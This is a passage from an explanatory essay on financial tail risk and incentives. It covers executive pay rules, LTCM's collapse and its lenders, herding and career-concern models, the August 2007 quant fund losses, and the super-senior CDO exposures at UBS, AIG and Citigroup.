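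*Yesterday's Heroes* (Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, 2015) suggests that risk may determine pay rather than the other way round. Managers who dislike risk want more pay to hold shares in a volatile firm, so a risky firm has to pay more even if its managers did nothing to make it risky. An earlier version found that, among financial firms of similar size, those with higher executive pay had more volatile shares and more exposure to subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). Cheng and colleagues found no such link with insider ownership or the quality of governance, but risky firms had more institutional investors, such as pension funds. According to Tuck School of Business' *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, Cheng sees the bosses as highly paid servants who did what shareholders wanted.

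By all these accounts, many of the executives probably did not know how much tail risk they were carrying. Stakes and penalties deter people who suspect a danger and may give others a reason to look for one, but they do little to stop an executive who has looked and sincerely concluded that the bank is safe.

### Deferral and clawback in law

After the crisis, governments mostly turned to deferral, which makes bankers wait for part of their bonuses, and clawback, which lets the bank take a bonus back. In the United States, section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, required regulators to write rules against pay that encourages inappropriate risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and again in 2016. The 2016 version would have made senior executives at the largest firms wait at least four years for 60% of their bonuses, and allowed clawback for seven years after that.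 Several agencies proposed it again in 2024 without the Federal Reserve, but fifteen years after the Act, regulators had still not issued a final rule.

Another section of the Act has had more effect. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses that executives earned based on accounts later found to be wrong. The rule would not apply to a manager like Oz, whose accounts are accurate every year, including the year the fund collapses.

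The United Kingdom adopted much stricter rules and has since relaxed them. The most senior bankers used to wait at least seven years for the last part of a deferred bonus, and received none of it in the first three. In October 2025, regulators cut the wait to four years and allowed payments to begin after one. Banks can claw back bonuses for at least seven years, but it is harder to recover money that a banker has spent than to withhold it.

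Rare losses are less likely to appear during the shorter wait. If a position has a 5% chance of disaster each year, the chance of a disaster is 30% within seven years but only 19% within four. Even the seven-year wait would leave most such bonuses untouched.

Some research supports deferral, but mostly in forms that these laws do not use. DeMarzo and colleagues find that it is worth deferring more of a manager's pay when the manager could be gambling secretly. Makarov and Plantin defend combining deferral with clawback on theoretical grounds, but their payment dates depend on the manager's record, whereas the British and proposed American rules set fixed minimum periods. Foster and Young concluded in 2010 that neither deferral nor clawback would stop managers from gaming their pay unless investors could also see the managers' positions and strategies.

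## Long-Term Capital Management and its lenders

Banks that lend to a hedge fund can demand to see its positions more easily than its investors can, because the fund needs bank credit to trade on a large scale. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which nearly failed in September 1998, borrowed from many of the world's largest banks, and they gave it generous terms without knowing what it owned.

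John Meriwether, who had led a celebrated group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded the fund, which began trading in February 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve.

### A convergence trade

LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart. It bought the cheaper one, sold the more expensive one and waited for the prices to converge. Many of these trades involved interest-rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. The fixed rate is usually a little higher than the yield on a government bond of the same maturity, and the difference is called the swap spread. If LTCM thought the spread was too narrow, it could buy government bonds with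 borrowed money and pay the fixed rate on a swap. The effects of a general change in interest rates on the two positions would then roughly cancel out, and LTCM would gain if the spread widened. If it thought the spread was too wide, it did the opposite.

*Arbitrage*, a study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that draws on interviews with the partners and their competitors, gives figures for one trade that bet on a wider gap. The position was worth $5 billion, but LTCM committed only $100 million to $125 million of its own capital. About $50 million of that was the margin its lenders required, and the rest was a reserve against losses. Within eight months the trade made $35 million, which was 0.7% of the position but 28% to 35% of the capital. A loss of 2.5% on the position would have used up all of that capital.

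Such trades tend to earn steady profits because temporary losses matter little to a trader who can wait. If the gap moves the wrong way, the trader can hold the position until the bond matures and the swap expires, and still collect the profit. Other traders usually see the same opportunity, and their purchases limit how far the gap can move.

A fund that trades with borrowed money may be unable to wait for a losing position to recover, because it has to hand over more collateral as the position loses value. If many funds hold the same position and a few must sell, their sales add to the other funds' losses and force some of them to sell too. LTCM had bet that swap spreads would narrow in the United States and Britain. Between early summer and September 1998, the average spread rose from 0.41 to 0.64 percentage points in the United States and from 0.52 to 0.92 in Britain. On $5 billion of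 ten-year bonds, each hundredth of a percentage point in the spread is worth a little under $4 million, so the American move would have cost about $85 million and the British one about $150 million.

LTCM also directly sold large quantities of five-year options on the S&P 500. In 1997 the prices of these options implied that the index would vary by 20% a year or more, although it had varied by only 10% to 13% for several years. LTCM hedged against movements in the index itself, but it would still lose money if the options became more expensive.

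### Four years of results

After fees, the fund's investors earned 19.9% in the last eleven months of 1994, 42.8% in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996. The fund made 61.5% before fees in 1996, so the managers took about a third of that year's gains. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, the 1999 report of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, puts the 1997 return at slightly less than 20%. By the end of 1997, investors who had stayed from the start had almost tripled their money.

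The returns were also steadier than LTCM had forecast. It had told investors to expect a standard deviation of 20% a year, and its risk model predicted 14.5%, but the actual figure was 11%.

At the end of 1997 LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to investors, which cut its capital by 36% to $4.8 billion. It apparently did not reduce its positions to match. MacKenzie's figures imply that its leverage was about 19 in August 1997, and MacKenzie reports about 27 for early 1998. At the end of August 1998 the fund still had more than $125 billion in assets.

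LTCM also held derivatives with a face value of more than $1.4 trillion: over $500 billion in futures, $750 billion in swaps and $150 billion in options and other contracts. (MacKenzie gives a higher figure for the swaps, $1.25 trillion.) Face value is much larger than the amount at risk, since the two sides of a swap exchange only the interest. Still, the Working Group thought LTCM's exposure to some market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio.

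### What the lenders saw

LTCM borrowed from about seventy-five firms, using securities as collateral, and traded derivatives privately with about fifty. Each firm knew its own trades with the fund and set a limit on them, but none knew the total. LTCM also avoided using the same firm for both halves of a trade, to make its strategies harder to copy. As a result, a bank might see only the half that looked like an ordinary bond purchase.

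The fund gave its lenders balance sheets and income statements that showed little about its risks or how concentrated they were. According to the Working Group, lenders accepted this because of the partners' stature, the fund's impressive track record and the profits they hoped to make from the relationship. *When Genius Failed*, Feldman's (2000) review of Roger Lowenstein's book about the fund, likewise describes banks that relied on the partners' reputations and did not know how much LTCM owed in total.

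Some banks wanted to own part of the fund as well as lend to it. Most of LTCM's capital came from financial institutions, particularly banks. Shirreff's *Another fine mess at UBS* describes how Union Bank of Switzerland sold LTCM a seven-year option, worth $300 million, to buy shares in LTCM's fund. The bank then bought shares in the fund to hedge the option. A lender that had a stake in the fund's success, or hoped to get one, had less reason to press for tougher terms.

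Most banks asked LTCM for collateral, but usually only enough to cover what it owed at current prices. Suppose LTCM owes a bank $10 million on a swap and has handed over $10 million in government bonds. If the fund defaults, the bank needs time to replace the swap, and if the cost of replacing it rises by $5 million in the meantime, the bank loses that amount. Lenders can demand extra collateral at the outset to cover this risk, but the Working Group found that competition for hedge funds' business had led many to stop doing so.

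This practice allowed LTCM to build huge positions with little capital. It also made each bank feel safer than it was. A bank might judge that it could quickly replace its own swaps if LTCM defaulted, but dozens of firms would be trying to replace theirs at the same time. Neither LTCM nor its lenders had fully considered this possibility.

The Working Group concluded that no investor or lender had provided an effective check on the fund's overall activities, so only its own managers limited its size and leverage. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the US Congress's auditors, also found that weak credit controls at banks and brokers had allowed the fund to become too large and too indebted. The Working Group recommended more disclosure by hedge funds and stricter credit controls by their lenders, but no direct limit on hedge funds' borrowing. Lenders had already tightened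 their terms, but the report warned that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time".

### The losses and the rescue

By the end of July 1998, LTCM's capital had fallen about 15% since January, to $4.1 billion. On 17 August, Russia devalued its currency and defaulted on some of its debt. LTCM owned few Russian assets, but investors worldwide rushed to buy the safest and most liquid securities, which were often the ones LTCM had sold. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August and $1.8 billion over the month, or 44% of its capital. It had $2.3 billion left, and its leverage ratio was now more than 50.

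On 2 September Meriwether faxed investors an estimate of the August loss and invited them to put in more money. Merton recalled that the letter was on the internet within five minutes. Other traders began to avoid or sell whatever they thought LTCM owned. The hurricane bonds LTCM held, which lose value if a severe storm strikes, fell by 20% even though hurricanes had not become more likely.

Banks that had bought options from LTCM now had a reason to value them as highly as possible. A higher price entitled them to more collateral, which they could keep if the fund failed. Because there were few trades, LTCM could not easily prove the banks' prices wrong. The index options cost the fund around $1 billion, nearly half its September losses.

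GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000) records that officials learned the full size of LTCM's positions only when they visited its offices on 20 September. LTCM estimated that its seventeen largest counterparties could lose between $3 billion and $5 billion if it defaulted. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the main lenders together, and on 23 September fourteen of them agreed to rescue the fund.

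Fourteen of LTCM's lenders put in about $3.6 billion and received 90% of the fund. Eleven firms contributed about $300 million each, Société Générale $125 million, and Lehman Brothers and Paribas $100 million each. The original owners kept the other 10%, worth about $400 million. The lenders took control through an oversight committee and cut the managers' fees to 1% of assets plus 15% of gains above a minimum return. Bear Stearns, which handled many of LTCM's trades, declined to join. The government contributed no money. The fund had repaid the lenders' $3.6 billion by December 1999.

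### Whether the partners hid the risk

LTCM looks at first like a real version of Oz's fund because it sold options, told outsiders very little, charged high fees and collapsed after four excellent years. Its managers also had a reason to take more risk, because higher leverage raised both returns and fees per dollar invested.

But the partners treated their own money differently than Oz would have. Times Higher Education's *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge* reports that their stake grew from $150 million in 1994 to $1.6 billion in 1998, about a third of the fund. The fund's returns were too low to explain that growth, so the partners must have added a great deal of money, presumably including fees they could have taken out. The top executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, by contrast, had taken out large sums before their banks collapsed. Hoyt and Neale's *Long-Term Capital Management (A),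 Rise and Fall* (2001) reports that LTCM's partners lost their entire investments and that some went into debt.

The managers also gave up fees by returning $2.7 billion to investors, which would make sense if they believed the fund had more capital than it needed.

They had some grounds for that belief. Correlations between LTCM's positions had been 0.1 or less over five years, and the partners assumed 0.3 as a precaution. They tested the portfolio against imagined disasters, such as a stock market crash, and bought protection against a default by Italy. They had also made investors commit their money for at least three years so that the fund could wait out temporary losses. LTCM made money in 1994, its first year, when a sharp rise in interest rates caused heavy losses for many bond investors. MacKenzie found hardly anyone who could be shown to have called the fund reckless before the crisis.

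The partners seem to have been misled by their own record. Actual returns varied less than the model predicted, so they thought the model was cautious, but four and a half years was far too short to confirm that.

The losses of LTCM's partners show that they did not expect the fund to collapse, but they do not show that the partners were open with their lenders. LTCM kept its trades secret so that competitors could not copy them, which left its lenders as poorly informed as if it had been hiding tail risk on purpose.

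### Correlation, imitation and leverage

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, argues that LTCM severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets. It used the same recent data to choose positions and to measure their risk. Searching recent data for high profits at low risk tends to turn up positions whose dangers have not yet appeared in that data. In Jorion's view, LTCM's positions resembled short positions in options.

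The Working Group also found that the fund was less diversified than it seemed. LTCM traded in many countries and types of assets, but most of its positions would gain if markets became calmer and lose if investors became frightened. In the crisis, the correlations between these positions rose to about 0.7.

Higher correlations explain only part of the loss. The risk model's standard deviation of 14.5% a year is about 4.2% a month. If the fund had thirteen equal positions, raising their correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase that to 6%. The fund's capital had also fallen from $7.5 billion before it paid investors back to $4.1 billion at the end of July, which raises the monthly figure to about 11%. The August loss was four times as large, so the individual positions must also have moved much further than seemed likely from LTCM's data.

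MacKenzie attributes these extreme moves largely to imitation. LTCM's success had led other funds and banks to look for similar trades, and many ended up with overlapping positions. In July 1998 Salomon closed its American arbitrage desk, which held some of the same trades as LTCM. It assigned the selling to another department, which was not responsible for the losses and so had little reason to sell slowly. After the Russian default, other holders sold too, some because managers or investors had lost their nerve and some because they had reached their value-at-risk limits. The run on LTCM in September then increased its losses.

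Price movements offer some support for this account. Swap spreads rose by 0.23 percentage points in the United States and 0.40 in Britain, but by only 0.06 in France, where LTCM had bet on a wider spread. A general move to safety would probably not have produced such a large difference. The volatility implied by option prices rose by 7 to 9.5 percentage points for five stock indices on which LTCM had sold options, but by 4.7 points for the main Japanese index, on which it had not. There are only a few such comparisons, and the data come from a firm that LTCM's partners later founded. The comparisons also cannot separate sales by imitators from the run on LTCM itself, because both would have moved the same prices.

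The Working Group emphasized leverage most. With much less debt, LTCM could have survived the same price movements and waited for them to reverse. In one trade, it bet that shares in Royal Dutch would fall relative to shares in Shell, which had a claim on the same oil group's income. The price gap widened from about 8% in 1997 to more than 17% in the crisis, but had disappeared by the spring of 2001.

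MacKenzie objects that leverage explains why LTCM was vulnerable but not why prices moved so far, and that the five largest investment banks also had an average leverage of 27. The comparison is limited because the banks had other income and sources of cash, and because the same ratio of assets to capital can involve very different amounts of risk.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investors again rushed into safe assets, but the partners' new fund roughly broke even that month. MacKenzie's explanation is that far less money was in such trades by then. The new fund also had less leverage, so its survival fits the Working Group's explanation equally well.

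A lender with a full list of LTCM's positions could have seen the leverage, and perhaps that many of the trades depended on calm markets. The list would not have shown how many other firms held the same trades. Even LTCM's partners, who knew the fund had imitators, did not know how much those firms held or how quickly they would have to sell.

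## Career concerns, herding and shared tail risk

Other firms copied LTCM because its trades seemed to make money. A manager can also have a reason to copy a trade that will probably lose money. Employers judge a manager's ability by choices as well as results, and a mistake does less harm to a manager's reputation if everyone else made it too. In economics, "career concerns" are worries about how employers will judge one's ability. "Herding" means making the same choices as one's peers because employers or clients compare them.

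### Why a manager copies a colleague

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may imitate others and ignore valuable information of their own. In their model, two managers, here called Ann and Ben, decide whether to make an investment. Ann decides first, and Ben sees her choice before making his. Each may or may not be able, and neither they nor their employers know. Each privately receives a good or bad signal about the investment, which is informative if the manager is able and noise otherwise. Once the result is known, employers use it and both choices to revise their opinions of the managers' ability. The managers care only about these opinions.

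Suppose the investment is equally likely to be good and earn $10 million or to be bad and lose $15 million. Each manager has a 50% chance of being able. Able managers' signals are right 80% of the time and other managers' signals are right half the time, so a signal from someone of unknown ability is right 65% of the time. Ann receives a good signal and invests, with an expected gain of $1.25 million. Ben then receives a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, so the odds are even again and investing would lose $2.5 million on average. Ben would decline if the money were his own.

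Scharfstein and Stein assumed that able managers tend to receive the same signal, because they are all observing something real. In the extreme case they always do, so a disagreement proves that at least one manager is not able. If employers believed that Ben was following his own signal, they would put his chance of being able at:

| Ben's choice | If he turns out right | If he turns out wrong |
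|---|---|---|
| Same as Ann's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from Ann's | 53% | 13% |

Ben has an even chance of being right whatever he does. Copying Ann would give him an average reputation of 56%, and contradicting her only 33%, so he invests. Employers who realize he would copy her anyway learn nothing from his choice and still give him a 50% chance of being able, which is better than the 33% he would get by contradicting her.

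Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers' signals to be correlated in this way. If the signals in the example were independent, employers would care only about whether Ben was right, and at even odds he would gain nothing by copying. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, showed that this holds only in a special case. If the investment starts with a 55% chance of being good, the chance is still 55% after two contradictory signals, so Ben is more likely to be right if he invests. Copying Ann then gives him an average reputation of 47%, compared with 43% for declining, even though the investment loses $1.25 million on average. Herding can therefore occur without correlated signals, although correlation makes it more likely.

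Managers who know something about their own ability herd less, because contradicting a colleague can be a sign of confidence. In the original example with even odds, the formulas in Ottaviani and Sørensen imply that Ben always copies Ann if a manager with private grounds for confidence is less than 67% likely to be able. With independent signals the threshold is 55%, so between 55% and 67% Ben always copies Ann only if their signals are correlated. Above the threshold, some managers without private grounds for confidence contradict their colleagues just to look able, which also wastes money.

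### The manager who stays out

Dissent is harder when the trade has tail risk, because the trade succeeds in most years. Suppose it adds three percentage points to a fund's return in a calm year but has a 10% chance each year of collapsing and costing the fund 40 points. On average it loses 1.3 points a year. A manager who calculates this and avoids the trade will trail competitors by three points in every calm year.

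If the employer dismisses anyone who trails for two years in a row, the manager who stayed out has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of losing the job before the collapse. A manager who joined the trade keeps the job until the trade collapses, and the employer then excuses the loss because competitors lost just as much. Rajan describes the same reasoning among established fund managers, who buy the shares in their benchmark even when they suspect they are overpriced.

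Managers who look only a few years ahead might join even without the excuse. If the employer dismissed everyone caught in the collapse, a manager who joined would still have only a 19% chance of losing the job within two years, and it would take 16 years for that chance to exceed 81%. A more patient employer would help, but it would have to tolerate seven years of lagging results to give a manager who stayed out a better than even chance of being proved right. If the chance of collapse were 1% a year, the employer would have to wait 69 years.

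Comparing managers with their peers is sound under Holmström's rule, because competitors' losses help show how much of a fund's loss came from the market. But managers choose how exposed they are to a market collapse, and if they all make the same bad choice, comparing them cannot reveal it. DeMarzo and colleagues proposed a bonus for surviving a crisis, which would reward a manager who avoided this exposure, but only if that manager still had the job when the crisis came.

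### Booms and rescues

Rajan argued that herding and hidden tail risk reinforce each other in a boom. Managers conceal tail risk in investments outside their benchmark, but stay close to their peers on investments inside it, where clients can easily see a difference. Herding pushes prices further from what the assets are worth, which makes a sudden large fall more likely, and managers who have sold protection have to pay when it happens. Each manager also takes comfort from knowing that competitors would suffer too.

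Rajan thought the combination especially dangerous when interest rates were low after a period of high rates. Low rates start the rise in asset prices. They also give insurers that have promised fixed returns an incentive to buy riskier assets, because safe ones no longer earn enough to cover those returns. Banks may not restrain the boom, since they profit from creating whatever assets are in demand.

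The fear of dismissal can also drive managers out of a market together. *Fund Managers, Career Concerns, and Asset Price Volatility*, by Guerrieri and Kondor, presents a model in which investors use past performance to decide which managers to dismiss. When a bond seems likely to default, managers without special information prefer riskless assets because they might lose their jobs if it does. Their career concerns therefore make prices react more strongly to changes in economic conditions.

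Bank owners may prefer that their banks fail together if they expect a rescue. Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing. If one fails alone, the other buys it and its owners get nothing. If both fail, no buyer is left, so the government rescues both and the owners keep their shares. When the banks lend to unrelated industries, each has a 9% chance of failing alone and there is a 1% chance that both fail. When they lend to the same industry and always fail together, neither set of owners ever loses its bank, but the chance of both failing rises from 1% to 10%.

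Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer analysed this problem in 2007 as "too many to fail". They found that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones. In a 2012 model by Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole, the authorities cannot aim their support precisely at the banks that need it. Refusing help becomes harder as more banks finance long-term loans with short-term borrowing, so each bank that takes this risk makes the risk more attractive to the others.

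The incentive depends on who benefits from the rescue. If the government saved the two banks in the example but wiped out their owners, each bank's owners would lose everything 10% of the time whether or not the banks lent to the same industry, so they would gain nothing from failing together.

### Correlation that appears only in a crisis

Trustees who spread their money across many funds usually check that the funds' returns are not closely correlated. A correlation of 0 means two funds' returns have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means they move in step. Lo calculated how little this check can reveal about a rare common shock. He used a model of what physicists call phase-locking, in which things that had moved independently suddenly move together.

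In Lo's example, each fund's return normally varies independently of the others. With probability 0.001 in any period, a shock hits all the funds at once, and its variance is ten times that of a fund's ordinary returns. If the ordinary variance is 1, the shock's variance is 10. Over all periods, the shock adds 0.001 × 10, or 0.01, to each fund's variance and to the covariance between any two funds, so the variance is 1.01 and the covariance is 0.01. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, or just under 1%. In a period when the shock hits, the covariance is 10 and the variance is 11, so the correlation is 91%. A shock with a larger variance would bring it closer to 100%.

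Trustees with five years of monthly returns probably could not measure even the 1%. About 94% of such records would contain no shock, and chance alone typically moves a correlation measured over sixty months by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

The shock also removes most of the benefit of owning many funds. If the trustees divide their money equally among twenty funds, the portfolio's standard deviation is normally less than a quarter of a single fund's. When the shock arrives, the portfolio's standard deviation is about fourteen times its normal level.

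Lo does not explain where the shock comes from. Funds could sell protection against different events and find that one crisis triggers all of those events, as LTCM found that its trades all depended on calm markets. Funds with quite different positions could also depend on the same lenders.

### Evidence from young fund managers

The best test of whether career concerns make managers conform uses American mutual funds, whose holdings and managers are public. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers of stock funds from 1992 to 1994. They counted as dismissed any manager who left a fund and then either disappeared from the industry or managed less money elsewhere. By this measure, 15.5% of managers were dismissed each year, though some probably left by choice.

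Poor results raised the chance of dismissal most for young managers. Underperforming by ten percentage points, after adjusting for risk, raised it by about 7 points for a manager of average age (44) and by 14 points for a 34-year-old.

Young managers whose funds differed from similar funds were also more likely to be dismissed, even after Chevalier and Ellison accounted for returns. They measured how much each fund's allocation across industries differed from that of similar funds. For a 35-year-old who trailed the market, a one-standard-deviation increase in this difference raised the chance of dismissal by 4.5 percentage points. For one who beat the market, the estimate was 2 points, which could be due to chance. Chevalier and Ellison mention Jeff Vinik, who left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 after press criticism of his large bets on technology shares and then on cash and bonds. The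 fund had outperformed 80% of growth funds in 1995.

Managers behaved as these incentives would suggest. A manager ten years younger than average had an industry mix about 11% closer to the typical fund's, and two measures of risk showed a similar pattern. Chevalier and Ellison also cite studies showing that economic forecasters and stock analysts stay closer to the consensus when they are younger. A later study, Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche's *Performance Isn't Everything*, likewise found that managers' careers depended largely on past returns and flows of money into funds.

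This is good evidence that career concerns lead to conformity, but it does not show that they lead to shared tail risk. Mutual fund companies promise investors a particular style, so they have legitimate reasons to discipline a manager who abandons it. The pattern of dismissals also discouraged ordinary gambles, because a young manager had more to lose from a bad year than to gain from a good one. For managers under 45, each percentage point below the market raised the chance of dismissal by about 1.7 points, while each point above it reduced the chance by only 0.3. But a trade that adds a few points almost every year would protect such a manager from dismissal until it collapsed.

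Rajan expected established managers to herd more and unproven ones to take more tail risk, which seems to contradict Chevalier and Ellison's findings. The two claims are only partly comparable, because Rajan's evidence is about young funds and Chevalier and Ellison's is about young managers. A manager could also hold a conventional mix of shares and still have a hidden tail risk that Chevalier and Ellison's measures would miss.

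### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to pick shares suffered the worst losses in their history. They bought some shares and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so that market-wide movements would largely cancel out. On 7 and 8 August the main American share index rose, yet these funds lost heavily. The press reported that they lost 5% to 30% over the month.

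Because the funds kept their positions secret, Khandani and Lo studied a simple strategy of the same kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. Before trading costs, its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as far more money went into such funds. By 2007 it would have needed leverage of about nine to match what it had earned with leverage of two in 1998.

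With leverage of eight, the simulated strategy lost 4.6% on Tuesday, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday. On Friday it gained 23.7%, leaving it down only 1.7% for the week. A manager who had cut positions on Wednesday or Thursday, as many did, would have missed much of the recovery.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Its sales moved prices against funds with similar positions, which then sold too, as LTCM's imitators had in 1998. The rebound supports this explanation, because prices would probably have stayed down if the sales had reflected bad news about the companies. The losses were also largest among medium-sized companies, where such funds were most likely to trade. In August 1998, when LTCM was losing billions, the same strategy had shown no sign of stress.

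This evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative. Using transactions data, Khandani and Lo (2011) later found signs of a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August, a day before the simulated strategy's large losses began. They also concluded that traders who normally stood ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew starting on 8 August, which would have made prices more sensitive to each sale.

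### Other reasons for similar positions

The losses of August 2007 show that many funds held similar positions. Khandani and Lo point to shared data and methods. The funds searched the same price histories and found the same patterns, and many used risk models from the same few suppliers, so managers who had never met could end up owning the same shares. Career concerns were probably not the main reason, because a manager cannot easily gain a reputation for conformity through trades that nobody else can see.

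Managers may also copy one another because a competitor's trade is evidence about an investment. Ben could reasonably follow Ann with his own money if her choice was better evidence than his own signal. When many people decide in turn, they may all copy the first few and ignore their own signals, which economists call an informational cascade. But Romano reports in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics* that cascades are rare in markets where prices adjust continuously, because each purchase raises the price and the next buyer needs a better reason to follow. Cascades can still occur when traders are uncertain about several things at once.

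Short horizons can also lead traders to study the same information. A trader who must sell next month profits from information only if other traders learn it by then. *Herd on the Street*, by Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, shows that such traders may all study the same information even if it has nothing to do with what the asset is worth.

Regulation can have a similar effect. Rules that let banks hold certain bonds with little capital give every bank a reason to buy them. Rules that limit insurers to highly rated bonds may force many insurers to sell after the same downgrade.

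The difference between young and old managers is the best evidence that career concerns have their own effect, because shared information or common rules would not obviously affect young managers more. The difference may still have another cause, such as inexperience. An employer could reduce the pressure to conform by giving managers longer to prove themselves, but this would not change positions that come from shared models, data or rules.

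## Banks before 2008 and the sidelining of risk managers

In the years before 2008, several of the world's largest banks each built up positions worth tens of billions of dollars by holding or insuring the safest slices of securities backed by American mortgages. Each bank had a risk function, whose staff measured the bank's risks and could object to or limit its positions. Unlike LTCM's lenders, these staff worked for the firm taking the risk and could ask to see its trades, but the positions kept growing until the summer of 2007.

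### The safest slices

A bank can sell home loans to investors by pooling thousands of them and selling claims on the payments, ranked in order of priority. When borrowers default, the lowest-ranked claims lose money first. Claims near the bottom were hard to sell, so banks gathered them from many pools into a new security, called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided it into ranked slices in the same way. The top slice, called super-senior, ranked above even the other slices rated AAA, the highest credit rating.

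Suppose a CDO holds one low-ranking claim from each of a hundred mortgage pools, and each claim absorbs its pool's losses between 5% and 7%. The super-senior slice is the top 60% of the CDO, so it loses money only if the claims lose more than 40% of their combined value. If the pools' losses were independent, that would almost never happen. But a national fall in house prices hits every pool. If every pool loses 5%, the super-senior slice is untouched. At 6%, half of each claim is gone and the slice has lost a sixth of its value, and at 7% the slice is worthless.

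Holding such a slice for a little extra interest each year is much like selling a put option on American house prices with a strike price far below the market.

### UBS

In March 2006, the executive board of the Swiss bank UBS approved a growth plan to catch up with its rivals in bond trading. The plan did not mention subprime mortgages. *The Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (Kirkpatrick, 2009) summarises the report UBS sent its shareholders in April 2008. The bank's CDO desk bought mortgage securities, packaged them into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold the riskier slices, but kept as much as 60% of the CDOs it created. It earned about 0.2 percentage points a year more on what it kept than it paid the rest of the bank for funding.

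By the summer of 2007, the bank held $50 billion of super-senior slices. At 0.2%, these would bring in about $100 million a year. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's investigation, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), puts the write-downs on them at about $21.7 billion by the middle of 2008, or roughly 217 years of that income. If a loss of this size had even a 0.46% chance of happening in any year, the position would have lost money on average. Ruling out a chance that high would take about 650 years without such a loss, and CDOs of this kind were only a few years old.

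The desk could profit from such a thin margin only because its funding was cheap. UBS had a high credit rating and lent to all its businesses on the same terms, regardless of what they bought or how hard it would be to sell. Raising the internal interest rate by a fifth of a percentage point would have wiped out the income. Keeping the super-senior slices also let the desk earn fees on the rest of each CDO. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that, towards the end of the boom, the CDO business worked only because banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep the slices that nobody else wanted.

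UBS hedged many of the slices and booked the income immediately. Sometimes it bought full protection from specialist bond insurers, which were more likely to fail if CDOs collapsed. At other times it bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. It then treated the slices as fully hedged and counted them as zero in its value-at-risk figures, so they did not appear in the reports that senior managers read. According to *UBS gives a candid account of where it all went wrong*, the bank tended to choose these cheap partial hedges over full insurance. A desk of at most 35 to 40 people produced about $12 billion of write-downs in 2007, two-thirds of the bank's total for the year.

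The usual limits did not stop the desk from adding to its CDO positions. UBS had no cap on the total face value of those positions until the third quarter of 2007. It approved trades one at a time, often after the desk already owned the securities. In March 2007, the bank's group risk committee rejected hard limits on the size of the balance sheet. Fortune's *How UBS came undone* (2008) describes how the desk bought billions of dollars more in the second quarter and its managers asked for higher limits.

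UBS also had an early warning and learned too little from it. Dillon Read Capital Management, a hedge fund that UBS had set up internally, lost money on subprime securities early in 2007, and UBS closed it in May. The internal auditors pointed out that a CDO's lower slices could be wiped out quickly in a falling market, which made a AAA rating on a CDO different from a AAA rating on a government bond. The risk committee asked for a thorough check for similar positions in the investment bank, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The chairman's office and the chief executive first saw the full super-senior position on 6 August 2007.

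UBS's total write-downs reached $42.8 billion by mid-2008. The super-senior slices made up about half. Much of the rest came from other AAA mortgage securities and from the closed hedge fund, so different departments had made versions of the same bet.

### AIG and Citigroup

AIG Financial Products, a unit of the American insurer AIG, took on the same risk without buying the slices. It sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a security defaults, and collected a small yearly fee for each. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, put the unit's exposure to mortgage securities at $79 billion and concluded that AIG's senior managers did not understand the swaps' terms.

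The unit had largely stopped selling new protection on subprime CDOs in early 2006 because it was worried about lending standards, but it kept the contracts it had already sold. Many of them required AIG to hand over collateral if the insured slices fell in price or if AIG lost its high credit rating. AIG therefore ran out of cash long before most of the slices defaulted, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. Anyone who analyzed only whether the slices would eventually pay out would have missed this danger.

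Citigroup had about $43 billion of super-senior exposure. It held $18 billion directly and had promised to buy $25 billion of short-term debt backed by other slices if investors stopped buying it. That promise was close to an actual put option. Charles Prince, the chief executive, told the commission that $40 billion of top-rated paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet would not have caught his attention. He resigned in November 2007, when Citigroup announced the size of its losses.

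### How good years weaken objections

A risk manager who had persuaded UBS to hold only $10 billion of super-senior slices would have cost the desk about $80 million a year in income, plus the fees on CDOs it could no longer create. Everyone at the bank could have seen that cost, but the benefit would have been invisible in almost every year. Each year without large losses would also have made the risk manager's objection look worse, though such a year was almost no evidence against it. The traders received bonuses for the profits.

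Risk models based on recent prices add to the problem. Suppose a desk may take positions with a one-day value at risk of up to $5 million. If prices vary half as much after several calm years, the desk can double its positions without exceeding the limit. The super-senior slices had almost no price history, so some banks used the history of AAA corporate bonds instead. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a report by bank regulators from five countries, found that the banks with larger losses tended to assume the slices would be as stable as those bonds had been.

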